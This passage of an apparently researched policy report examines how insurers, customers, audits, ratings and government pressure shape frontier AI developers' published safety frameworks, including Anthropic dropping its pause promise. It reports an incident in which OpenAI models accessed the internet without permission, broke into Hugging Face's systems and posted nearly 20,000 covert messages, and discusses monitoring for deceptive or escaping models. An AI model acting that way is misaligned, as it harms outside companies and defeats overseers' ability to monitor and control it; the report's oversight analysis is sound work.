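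Even the higher figure would give OpenAI's insurers only modest leverage. In the earlier example of a $10 billion risk, an insurer with $300 million at stake saved $0.6 million a year from a safeguard that cost $5 million. OpenAI could also give up the cover and lose relatively little if it disliked the insurers' demands.

OpenAI has considered insuring itself with investors' money and has discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. CSIS says Anthropic has reportedly explored this too. A captive can set money aside for a year of heavy losses, but it doesn't bring in anyone independent to scrutinize the developer.

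In September 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright suit brought by authors. That is five times the upper estimate of OpenAI's reported insurance cover. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was partly using its own funds for potential settlements. The settlement shows that a developer with rich investors can survive a loss of this size, so insurers have less leverage when they threaten to withdraw a few hundred million dollars of cover. It doesn't show how the company would cope with a physical disaster.

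Anthropic warns in its October prospectus that insurers may lack both the money and the expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Although this is a warning rather than a measurement of what insurers could pay, the point about expertise bears on whether they can act as regulators. An insurer that doesn't understand the risk has little to teach the developer, while one that has too little money could still give good advice about the part of the risk it covers.

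Insurers have the most power over businesses that can't operate without insurance. An oil tanker needs liability insurance to dock at nearly any major port, and CSIS describes how the United States and its allies used this requirement in 2012 to cut Iran's oil exports. A frontier developer needs no comparable insurance to release a model. Some customers may require it to carry insurance, but they would probably accept an amount the market already sells.

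Developers also pass part of their risk on to customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose a company pays OpenAI $2 million a year and loses $30 million because of a faulty model. It could recover at most $2 million under those terms, and if its own insurer has excluded AI, it would bear the other $28 million. Large developers make an exception for intellectual property claims, but not for harms such as bodily injury or AI-driven cyberattacks.

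CSIS discusses OpenAI's insurance and the specialist policies, and Trout and colleagues discuss the new AI cover, but neither describes an insurer requiring a frontier developer to write or publish a safety plan. Insurance contracts are confidential, so one could contain such a requirement without outsiders knowing. But advocates of regulation by insurance would have good reason to publicize a case like this, and the examples they do give, such as Beazley's questions and AIUC-1, concern other kinds of company.

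### Whether exclusions are a useful warning

Insurers make their living by accepting other people's risks, so a company's board may take an AI exclusion as a sign that specialists looked at AI and didn't want to insure it. Trout and colleagues call exclusions a healthy correction. They also want insurers to exclude AI catastrophes that older policies cover by accident, partly to show everyone else that they need to prepare. A company without cover has more to lose, so it may take more care, which is the moral hazard argument in reverse. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to start asking to buy back the excluded cover, which would give insurers a chance to set conditions.

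The warning is crude, though. An exclusion may mean that insurers think AI is dangerous, or only that they can't tell how dangerous it is. Doyle's remark that there have been few claims fits the second explanation better. A blanket exclusion also treats every developer alike. If an insurer refuses to cover losses from any generative AI, customers can't get coverage by choosing a developer with a better safety plan, so publishing one doesn't win the developer any customers.

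CSIS accuses insurers of "regulating by withdrawal". It argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden, so exclusions could slow the adoption of AI without making it safer. "Effectively forbidden" may be too strong, since businesses have kept buying AI while exclusions spread, perhaps because many don't know about them. The claim that exclusions don't make AI safer is more convincing, because an insurer that refuses to cover a company has no policy to price, no right to inspect and no payment to withhold.

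Exclusions might still help indirectly. A customer that has lost its AI cover has a stronger reason to ask a developer what could go wrong, especially if the contract limits the developer's liability. But CSIS reports that even large customers routinely accept terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few of these developers to choose from.

Insurers may eventually return with better products, as they did after excluding cyberattacks from ordinary policies. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and critics doubt it has done much to improve security. Frontier developers expect to build far more capable models in much less than 20 years.

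An insurer could have pressed OpenAI for information after the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. It later asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions, but OpenAI had not agreed by the time CSIS published its report. An insurer covering OpenAI for such incidents could have refused to pay the claim until it saw the log.

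## Whether confidential disclosure is enough for customers and insurers

A confidential document would often give buyers and underwriters the safety information they want as well as a published one would, and sometimes better. An insurer that obtained OpenAI's log, for example, could have settled the claim without showing the log to anyone else. Yet the cases for customers and insurers both depend on the assumption that, if they want safety information, they will make the developer publish it.

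### Why a private answer can suit both sides

Suppose a bank asks Anthropic how much notice it would get before losing access to Claude. In a private answer, Anthropic could discuss the bank's own systems, include test results it would never publish, and make promises the bank could enforce under its contract. A public answer would probably be vaguer, because rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers could also read it.

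Private information can also be worth more when competitors don't have it. A bank that hears early about a restriction can arrange another supplier before its rivals start looking. Insurers guard their claims data for the same reason. Trout and colleagues expect such data to lose its value quickly because AI changes fast. If they are right, insurers would lose less by sharing it, but they would still need an incentive to do so.

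Developers gain from secrecy too. If thousands of buyers ask the same question about safety plans, a developer can post the answer once in a customer portal, where customers log in and accept confidentiality terms before downloading documents. This takes little more work than publication and attracts far less criticism. Some legal risk remains, since a customer could sue over a false statement and a court could order the developer to hand the document over, but other victims would first have to learn that the document existed.

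### What developers share through customer portals

Developers already share some security documents privately with customers. On OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, anyone can view the company's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but only customers with an account can read its latest SOC 2 report. On a public help page, Anthropic lists its certificates, including one for ISO/IEC 42001, and tells customers to request copies of its compliance documents through its portal.

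In its security terms, OpenAI also promises customers "summary details" of its yearly penetration tests, in which testers try to break into its services. By contrast, OpenAI wrote in a statement on the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it reports outside assessors' findings on a model's dangerous abilities in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

| OpenAI document | Who can see it | What a reader learns |
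|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Anyone | That its system for managing information security meets the standard |
| SOC 2 report | Customers with an account | What an auditor found about security, availability, confidentiality and privacy |
| Summary of penetration tests | Customers who ask | What the testers did and whether OpenAI has fixed the problems |
| Outside tests in a system card | Anyone | What evaluators such as METR found, if OpenAI includes it |

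The public can therefore see some evidence about dangerous abilities, while OpenAI shares the fuller evidence about routine security only with customers. A bank has good reason to want the SOC 2 report, but it would not learn from it what OpenAI would do if the company could no longer check its models.

OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report*, a download page on Salesforce's compliance site, shows how tightly a developer can restrict a report's readers. A customer may use the report only to evaluate OpenAI's services for itself or its affiliates, and may show it only to employees who need it and have signed confidentiality agreements. Sharing it with anyone else requires OpenAI's written consent. A customer legally compelled to disclose the report must warn OpenAI if the law allows, and help if OpenAI wants to contest the disclosure.

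These terms are reasonable for a security report but would be awkward for a safety plan. Suppose a bank read a developer's confidential plan and found no procedure for pausing a dangerous model. The bank could take its business elsewhere, but it couldn't warn other customers or publish a comparison with a rival's plan. It also couldn't show the plan without permission to its own insurer, which might have to pay for some of the damage.

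### What underwriters ask for, and Gallagher Re's complaint

Insurers can assess a client's AI systems and investigate failures in private. Trout and colleagues advise underwriters to ask about the safeguards on those systems, how well the client understands AI and how it governs AI use. They also recommend tests, sometimes including "chaos testing", which means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. An underwriter can work faster if the client already has an audit report. After a serious failure, the insurer could require a structured technical account of what went wrong before it settles the claim.

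The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued in its June 2026 report *Anthropic's Fourth Way* that insurers may struggle to get even private evidence about the most capable models. Developers had usually released models as open-source, open-weight (anyone can download the weights) or fully proprietary. Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, argues that Anthropic created a fourth category by giving Mythos only to selected partners.

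The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its findings, but Gallagher Re wants wider independent access for insurers. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock told Mixides (2026) in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*.

That seems a little strong for Mythos. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, did about as well as Mythos in the same hacking tests. Insurers could have studied GPT-5.5 to get a rough idea of what Mythos would let an attacker do. They could not have learned from it how often Mythos makes mistakes in a client's business, because models with similar abilities can fail in different ways.

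Gallagher Re is more convincing about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Top models now score so close to the maximum that the results barely distinguish them. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 95% on a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet got about 98% on a programming test. Developers also increasingly train models on the test material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.

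Benchmark scores can hide the differences that matter most to an insurer. Two models might each answer 98% of a bank's questions correctly, but one responds "I don't know" to the rest while the other gives made-up answers. The second would probably lead to many more claims, yet both would get the same score. The scores also don't show whether a failure would hit many clients at once.

Gallagher Re wants tests that use realistic inputs and deliberate attacks, as well as continued monitoring after release. Insurers could then offer more open developers better prices and terms. Pocock worries that without better tests, insurers will treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety. However, insurers could get most of what Gallagher Re wants through confidential access. Gallagher Re makes a good case for showing insurers more, but the public would benefit only if somebody also published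 the results.

### How private findings can become public

A certificate is the simplest way to publish a private assessment, but it leaves out nearly everything the assessor learned. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake a favorable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system. Customers need to know who did the assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out. Desai's company sells assessments and could gain from stricter standards, but the warning is fair.

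An audit summary can include those details. Under SB 315, which Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may impose confidentiality rules. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

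The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and that payment can't depend on the result.

A bank or insurer could use such a summary without seeing the secrets behind it. But the auditor checks only whether the developer complies with the law and its own framework, which may be vague. Even these limited audits are hard to enact. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York's legislators passed a similar audit requirement but later dropped it after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence.

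Voluntary audits may come sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five dated commitments is to publish the findings. Desai points out that the original September accord doesn't define independence either. A developer could therefore hire a firm to check safeguards that the firm had helped design.

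Insurers could publish lessons from accidents without identifying their clients. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database and the US government to run an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. They also want compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Their most encouraging precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice records and used them to produce advice that helped reduce deaths sharply. Anonymous records would help developers avoid each other's mistakes, but customers couldn't use them to choose a careful developer unless the records named the model.

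A customer or insurer could also write publication into its contract, for example by requiring the developer to release a summary of every outside audit within 30 days, as Illinois will. The contract would also need to set the audit's scope, because an auditor can't publish findings on what it didn't examine. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that OpenAI and METR agreed that METR's Hugging Face investigation would not cover how the agents' behavior had arisen during training. METR published its findings, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account of that subject.

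### AVERI's proposals and its Gemini pilot

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which aims to make outside audits of frontier developers normal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that public transparency isn't enough because many details are legitimately confidential. It proposes giving auditors deep, secure access to this material and defines four levels of assurance. A bank could in principle demand an audit at a particular level without seeing the evidence.

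AVERI does not plan to do most of the audits itself. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes its job as getting the practice started, partly through pilot projects. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, pressure from business customers and insurers could persuade developers to accept audits that no law requires. An audit lets a developer respond to customer pressure without publishing its secrets, but the auditor's independence then matters more, because customers have to trust conclusions they can't check.

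The institute takes no cash from frontier developers or their executives, though it accepts free use of models from several of them. For audits on a larger scale, Brundage has suggested that developers pay the auditor but not choose it. That would remove the hope of being rehired, which is an auditor's main reason to be lenient.

AVERI completed a pilot of double-blind AI evaluation with Google in August 2026. Normally an outside tester has to send its questions to the developer, which could then train later models on them. Developers could hand over the model instead, but they almost never do. AVERI and Google used an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. After both sides approved the code, AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted model went into the enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first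 double-blind AI evaluations* that AVERI couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions.

The protection was incomplete, since AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services helped verify the enclave. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also small and cheap. Still, the extra computing cost was probably under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, which should get cheaper with practice. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model this way with its own questions.

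AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. This was fine for testing the method, but a customer comparing Gemini with Claude learned nothing from it. The two sides decide in advance who receives the results from the enclave, so they could agree to publish the score next time and still keep the questions and weights secret.

### Which parts of a plan need to be public

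Security is the best reason to keep parts of a safety plan confidential. A list of attacks that still get past a model's filters would help a criminal. Gallagher Re cites data showing that attackers took an average of more than two years to exploit a disclosed software flaw in 2018, but about ten hours in 2026. A developer that published an unfixed weakness might have almost no time to repair it.

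Some evidence is also too commercially valuable to publish. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research has proposed letting outsiders examine unfinished versions of a model, because signs of scheming may appear during training and disappear before release. A developer could let an evaluator study those versions under strict controls but could hardly post them online.

Developers may also answer more frankly in private. A developer might admit to an underwriter that it doesn't know whether its monitoring would catch a deceptive model, but leave that out of a public document. The admission helps only if the underwriter understands why it matters. Few banks or insurers employ experts in controlling advanced AI, whereas any such expert can read and criticize a public plan.

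Even so, the company should publish what would make it pause, because outsiders need to see such commitments to compare developers and hold them to their word. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, critics could quote the promise it had dropped because the company had published it. If Anthropic had made that promise only in a customer portal, confidentiality terms might have kept customers from complaining in public. Advocacy groups raised a related concern in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which urged President Trump to publish the federal government's framework for reviewing frontier models.

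An insurer does have a selfish reason to want publication if it covers many businesses that use the same model, because a single fault could bring claims from all of them. A confidential warning would help the insurer set its prices, but a public one might help the businesses avoid the loss. The insurer loses this reason if its policies exclude failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues advise.

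## Which pressures explain what developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety documents that outsiders can quote back at them. Each document's publication date narrows down which pressures could have led to it. Sometimes the company has also given a reason for publishing, which is better evidence than timing, although companies tend to choose flattering reasons.

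### The record from 2023 to 2026

In the table, "stated" marks a cause that the company gave itself. The other causes are inferences from timing or content.

| Date | Developer | Publication or promise | Candidate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | OpenAI | *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on releasing stronger systems step by step | Founders' beliefs |
| March 2023 | Anthropic | *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay on how hard alignment might be | Founders' beliefs |
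| July 2023 | OpenAI | Promise of 20% of its computing power for safety research | Founders' and staff's beliefs; recruitment |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First safety framework, with a promise to pause | Founders' beliefs; wish to influence rivals and laws (stated) |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First safety framework | Anthropic's example; a British government request |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First safety framework | Rivals' examples; the Seoul summit |
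| May 2024 | All five | Seoul commitments | Governments; rivals |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Second framework; first framework; draft framework | Seoul deadline |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | *How we think about safety and alignment* | Founders' and staff's beliefs |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Second framework, which it may relax if a rival takes more risk | Rivals |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Staff's beliefs |
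| August 2025 | xAI | Final framework | Seoul commitments; EU law |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Third framework, with no promise to pause | Rivals; coming laws |
| By February 2026 | Anthropic | Separate framework for legal compliance | Law (stated) |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Third framework, with no general promise to pause | Rivals, slow governments, technical difficulty (all stated) |
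| By June 2026 | Meta | Second framework, which covers loss of control but drops a "stop" rule | Law; rivals |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Promises of lasting access for outside evaluators | Hugging Face breach (stated by Anthropic); rivals; Congress; staff |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Pilot with four outside evaluators | White House accord (stated) |

Customers and insurers don't appear in the last column, because none of these entries follows a known demand from either group.

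### Beliefs, rivals and the Seoul deadline

No law required Anthropic to publish the first framework, and no rival had published one yet, so its founders' beliefs are probably the main explanation. Anthropic later said it had hoped the framework would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, encourage rivals to adopt something similar, and perhaps shape later laws.

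Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and DeepMind took eight. In autumn 2023 the British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit it was hosting, and DeepMind's framework came out days before the next summit, in Seoul. Both rivals' documents resemble Anthropic's in tying stronger safeguards to particular abilities, which suggests imitation, but the summits explain their timing about as well. Imitation and government pressure probably both contributed.

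The evidence that governments influenced developers is stronger for 2025. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five in the table, signed voluntary commitments brokered by Britain and South Korea. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Meta and xAI published their first frameworks that month, although xAI's was a draft that the company didn't finish until August.

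Seoul does fairly well on the first three of the four tests for whether pressure worked. The demand named a document and a date, and the documents appeared. EU duties for developers were also approaching, but they didn't begin until August 2025, so they explain the February rush less well. However, the Future of Life Institute found that two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, had not published a framework by June 2026. The governments' deadline seems to have worked only on companies that were willing to respond to it.

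The fourth test is whether the change lasted, and the Seoul commitments do badly on it. The signers also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its severe risks below the limits they had set. The frameworks are still online, but four of the five developers have since weakened or dropped their own versions of that promise.

Anthropic's two frameworks help separate the effect of law from that of belief. GovAI points out that Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The voluntary policy existed long before any law required it, and Anthropic was free to weaken it.

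Employees' influence is harder to see in the dates, partly because they write many of these documents. DeepMind's safety team, for example, wrote its April 2025 report on AGI. Staff who have criticized a company from outside have had less effect on what it publishes. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Jan Leike said the company had not kept its promise about computing power for its safety teams. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman responded by reaffirming the pledge. A public account of how much computing power those teams had received would have settled the argument.

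### What the documents still lack

The institute's AI Safety Index is the most recent independent assessment of all five companies and covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. Its demanding standard for a full strategy requires a company to show that it could detect a misaligned system and reliably stop it from escaping human control. The company must also say when it would halt development and explain how it would prevent insiders from using a superintelligent system to seize political power.

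No company met that standard. The table gives each one's nearest document, its grades and one of the gaps that reviewers found.

| Developer | Nearest thing to an end-to-end plan | Framework grade | Existential safety grade | A gap in its framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) | B- | D+ | Thresholds are qualitative |
| OpenAI | *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) | C+ | D+ | Leaders can override the internal safety group |
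| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) | C | D | Unclear who could halt a release without the executives |
| Meta | Second safety framework (2026) | C- | F | Board has no stated power over releases |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (2025) | D | F | Nobody has defined authority to act on a threshold |

DeepMind's report is probably the most technically detailed. It covers systems roughly as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults, and focuses on two dangers, people misusing the systems and the systems pursuing aims of their own. It proposes to address the second by training the model to behave well and building security around it in case the training fails. Before releasing a model, developers would have to argue from evidence either that it lacks a dangerous ability or that they would catch it misbehaving. But the report is a safety team's research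 agenda and doesn't bind Google to anything. Five months after it appeared, the company's framework no longer mentioned pausing development.

OpenAI's document is more general. It sets out principles such as keeping humans in control and using several layers of defense, and links them to the company's work. Altman published another set in April 2026. *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore* (Harvey, 2026) lists them as democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. An outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken any of these.

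Korbak may have helped to write something closer to a plan. Korbak and colleagues mention that he co-authored "OpenAI's safety strategy", but they give no title, date or link. This could be an internal document or one that OpenAI published with a different title. The institute looked for an explicit public strategy at OpenAI for keeping AGI under control and found none, so if a fuller document was public by June, the institute missed it. Z.ai told the institute that it has an unpublished internal strategy, and OpenAI could have one too.

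The institute admits that it is hard to tell a company with a poor strategy from one that keeps a good strategy private, which is a limitation of all such ratings. Its grades for existential safety also reward research, which is the main reason the top three companies did better than the rest. For the period from 2023 to May 2026, the institute counted 46 relevant publications by Anthropic, 40 by DeepMind and 28 by OpenAI, compared with nine by Meta and none by xAI.

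Other gaps are visible in what the companies have published. None of them reported a controlled trial comparing how well people can do something harmful with and without its flagship model. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using its model widely for a period before outside testing finished.

Ratings might themselves put pressure on developers. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He noted that more than half of the companies now answer it, after showing little interest at first. This is modest evidence, since Tegmark has a stake in believing that the survey matters. xAI ignored this one after answering every earlier survey.

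### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI similar to an employee's. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests in areas including deception and hacking. But evaluators usually worked remotely and under conditions the company set. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it accessed the model remotely under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

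The Hugging Face breach made this arrangement look inadequate. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) says the trouble began two months before the disclosure, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI later noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other.

Members of Congress then began questioning OpenAI. Representative Greg Casar wrote to the company on August 10 and three weeks later received a reply, which Casar (2026) called "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs of what its models did. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked how the company had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. Blumenthal (2026) also asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, could see in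 their audit.

Altman made his promise three days later, on the same day that Amodei made a similar one for Anthropic. At least four causes are plausible:

- **Anthropic.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's pledge as a response to Amodei's. The shared date and similar terms support this.
- **The breach.** Amodei gave it as one of his reasons, so it influenced Altman at least indirectly.
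- **Congress.** Blumenthal had asked about evaluators' access, but to an audit already under way. He had not asked for a permanent arrangement.
- **Staff.** The July letter asked the US government for tools to pace AI development and did not request access for evaluators, so it fails the test of a specific demand.

Most likely, the breach created the need for such a promise and Anthropic's announcement determined its timing. Employees contributed less visibly. Korbak and colleagues count the summer's work with outside auditors among their proudest achievements at OpenAI, and without that work Altman would have had less reason to think closer access was practical.

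Outsiders quickly tried to make the promises more specific. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on September 18 that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had set conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic. After OpenAI fired Korbak and his colleagues, they worried that the company might use the dismissals to justify narrowing evaluators' access.

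On November 16, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four will independently evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and how well its models are aligned. The pilot's protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, dispute handling and publication. Publishing protocols for talking to staff is progress, because uncertainty about such contact was central to the October dispute.

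Even so, safety researchers say in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but agrees that the program doesn't provide employee-level access. This matters because an employee may hear about a problem that nobody thought to investigate, while an assessor with an agreed assignment is more likely to find only the kind of problem it covers.

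OpenAI says the pilot fulfills its commitments under the White House accord, which required the company to hire outside auditors by December 31. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise, which was more ambitious but had no deadline. So OpenAI has acted on the promise that had a deadline and involved a government, but has only partly fulfilled the one Altman made on his own. The pilot was less than three weeks old in early December, so it is too soon to say whether it will grow into what Altman described.

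### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 framework committed the company to pause training or delay releasing new models whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its safety measures. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a much narrower commitment to delay if it has a significant lead. Outside pressure did not prevent the change, which suggests that such pressure may not be enough to make a developer keep an expensive promise.

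The first of Anthropic's three main reasons was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now have enough biological knowledge to pass most of the quick tests of whether they could help with weapons. The company can therefore no longer easily argue that the risk is low, but passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

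Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. It argued that no company could meet the hardest requirements alone, citing a report by the research organization RAND, which concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it said this would defeat their purpose.

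One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. GovAI describes a further argument, that a company has a reason to deny reaching a threshold if reaching it could force the company to stop.

The ambiguity of the tests seems the weakest of these reasons. Anthropic says that when it was unsure about biological risk, it added the safeguards, and it could afford them. The main difficulty was the cost of later safeguards if competitors didn't adopt them.

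Critics replied that the promise was meant for this situation, because a commitment to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the developer. The blog thezvi reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 framework let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception by saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, though it would then urge the US government to regulate. GovAI's analysts already doubted that the company would ever pause, but they fault it for letting people think the promise was firm.

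They also argue that Anthropic could have kept more, by promising minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals or by requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level. They say that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

Under its old framework, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In one of the less noticed changes, Anthropic dropped that promise, though its risk reports may cover some of the same ground.

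OpenAI and DeepMind both softened their promises before Anthropic did, which supports part of Anthropic's defense. OpenAI's first framework allowed it to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. DeepMind's first framework said the company "would" put development on hold if it couldn't manage a risk, its second said it "may" do so, and its third didn't mention doing so.

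One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The retreat can't explain the earlier changes at OpenAI and DeepMind, but it might help explain Meta's second framework, which replaced the instruction to stop at its most serious threshold with "Develop with Mitigations". Anthropic's example had persuaded its rivals to publish frameworks, but not to keep the most demanding commitment in them.

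The groups that might have punished Anthropic for its decision mostly did not. No staff campaign to restore the promise became public, and the July letter from AI company employees contained no requests to Anthropic itself. No insurer is known to have changed its terms. Customers kept buying, and revenue grew quickly through the third quarter. Anthropic's largest known customer dispute, with the Pentagon, came in the same month as the decision but concerned limits on military use. The company also had little legal reason to keep the promise, which was in its voluntary framework, because it meets its duties under California law through a separate compliance framework.

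Anthropic lost the trust of some people who had relied on its word, and that may matter the next time it asks for credit. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change, yet the company's overall grade was C+, as it had been six months earlier, and it still ranked first. A relative ranking can't do much to discourage a company from retreating when its competitors are retreating too.

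Frequent revisions also make the framework harder to rely on. Anthropic lists three revisions in the 29 months before the February rewrite and four in the 19 weeks after it. An employee or customer who wants to hold the company to its current policy first has to check which version is in force.

Anthropic can still slow down without having promised to. Sellers (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, that the company had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. That is close to what GovAI had said Anthropic's own reasoning required. But a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and outsiders can't use the old framework to say when it should end.
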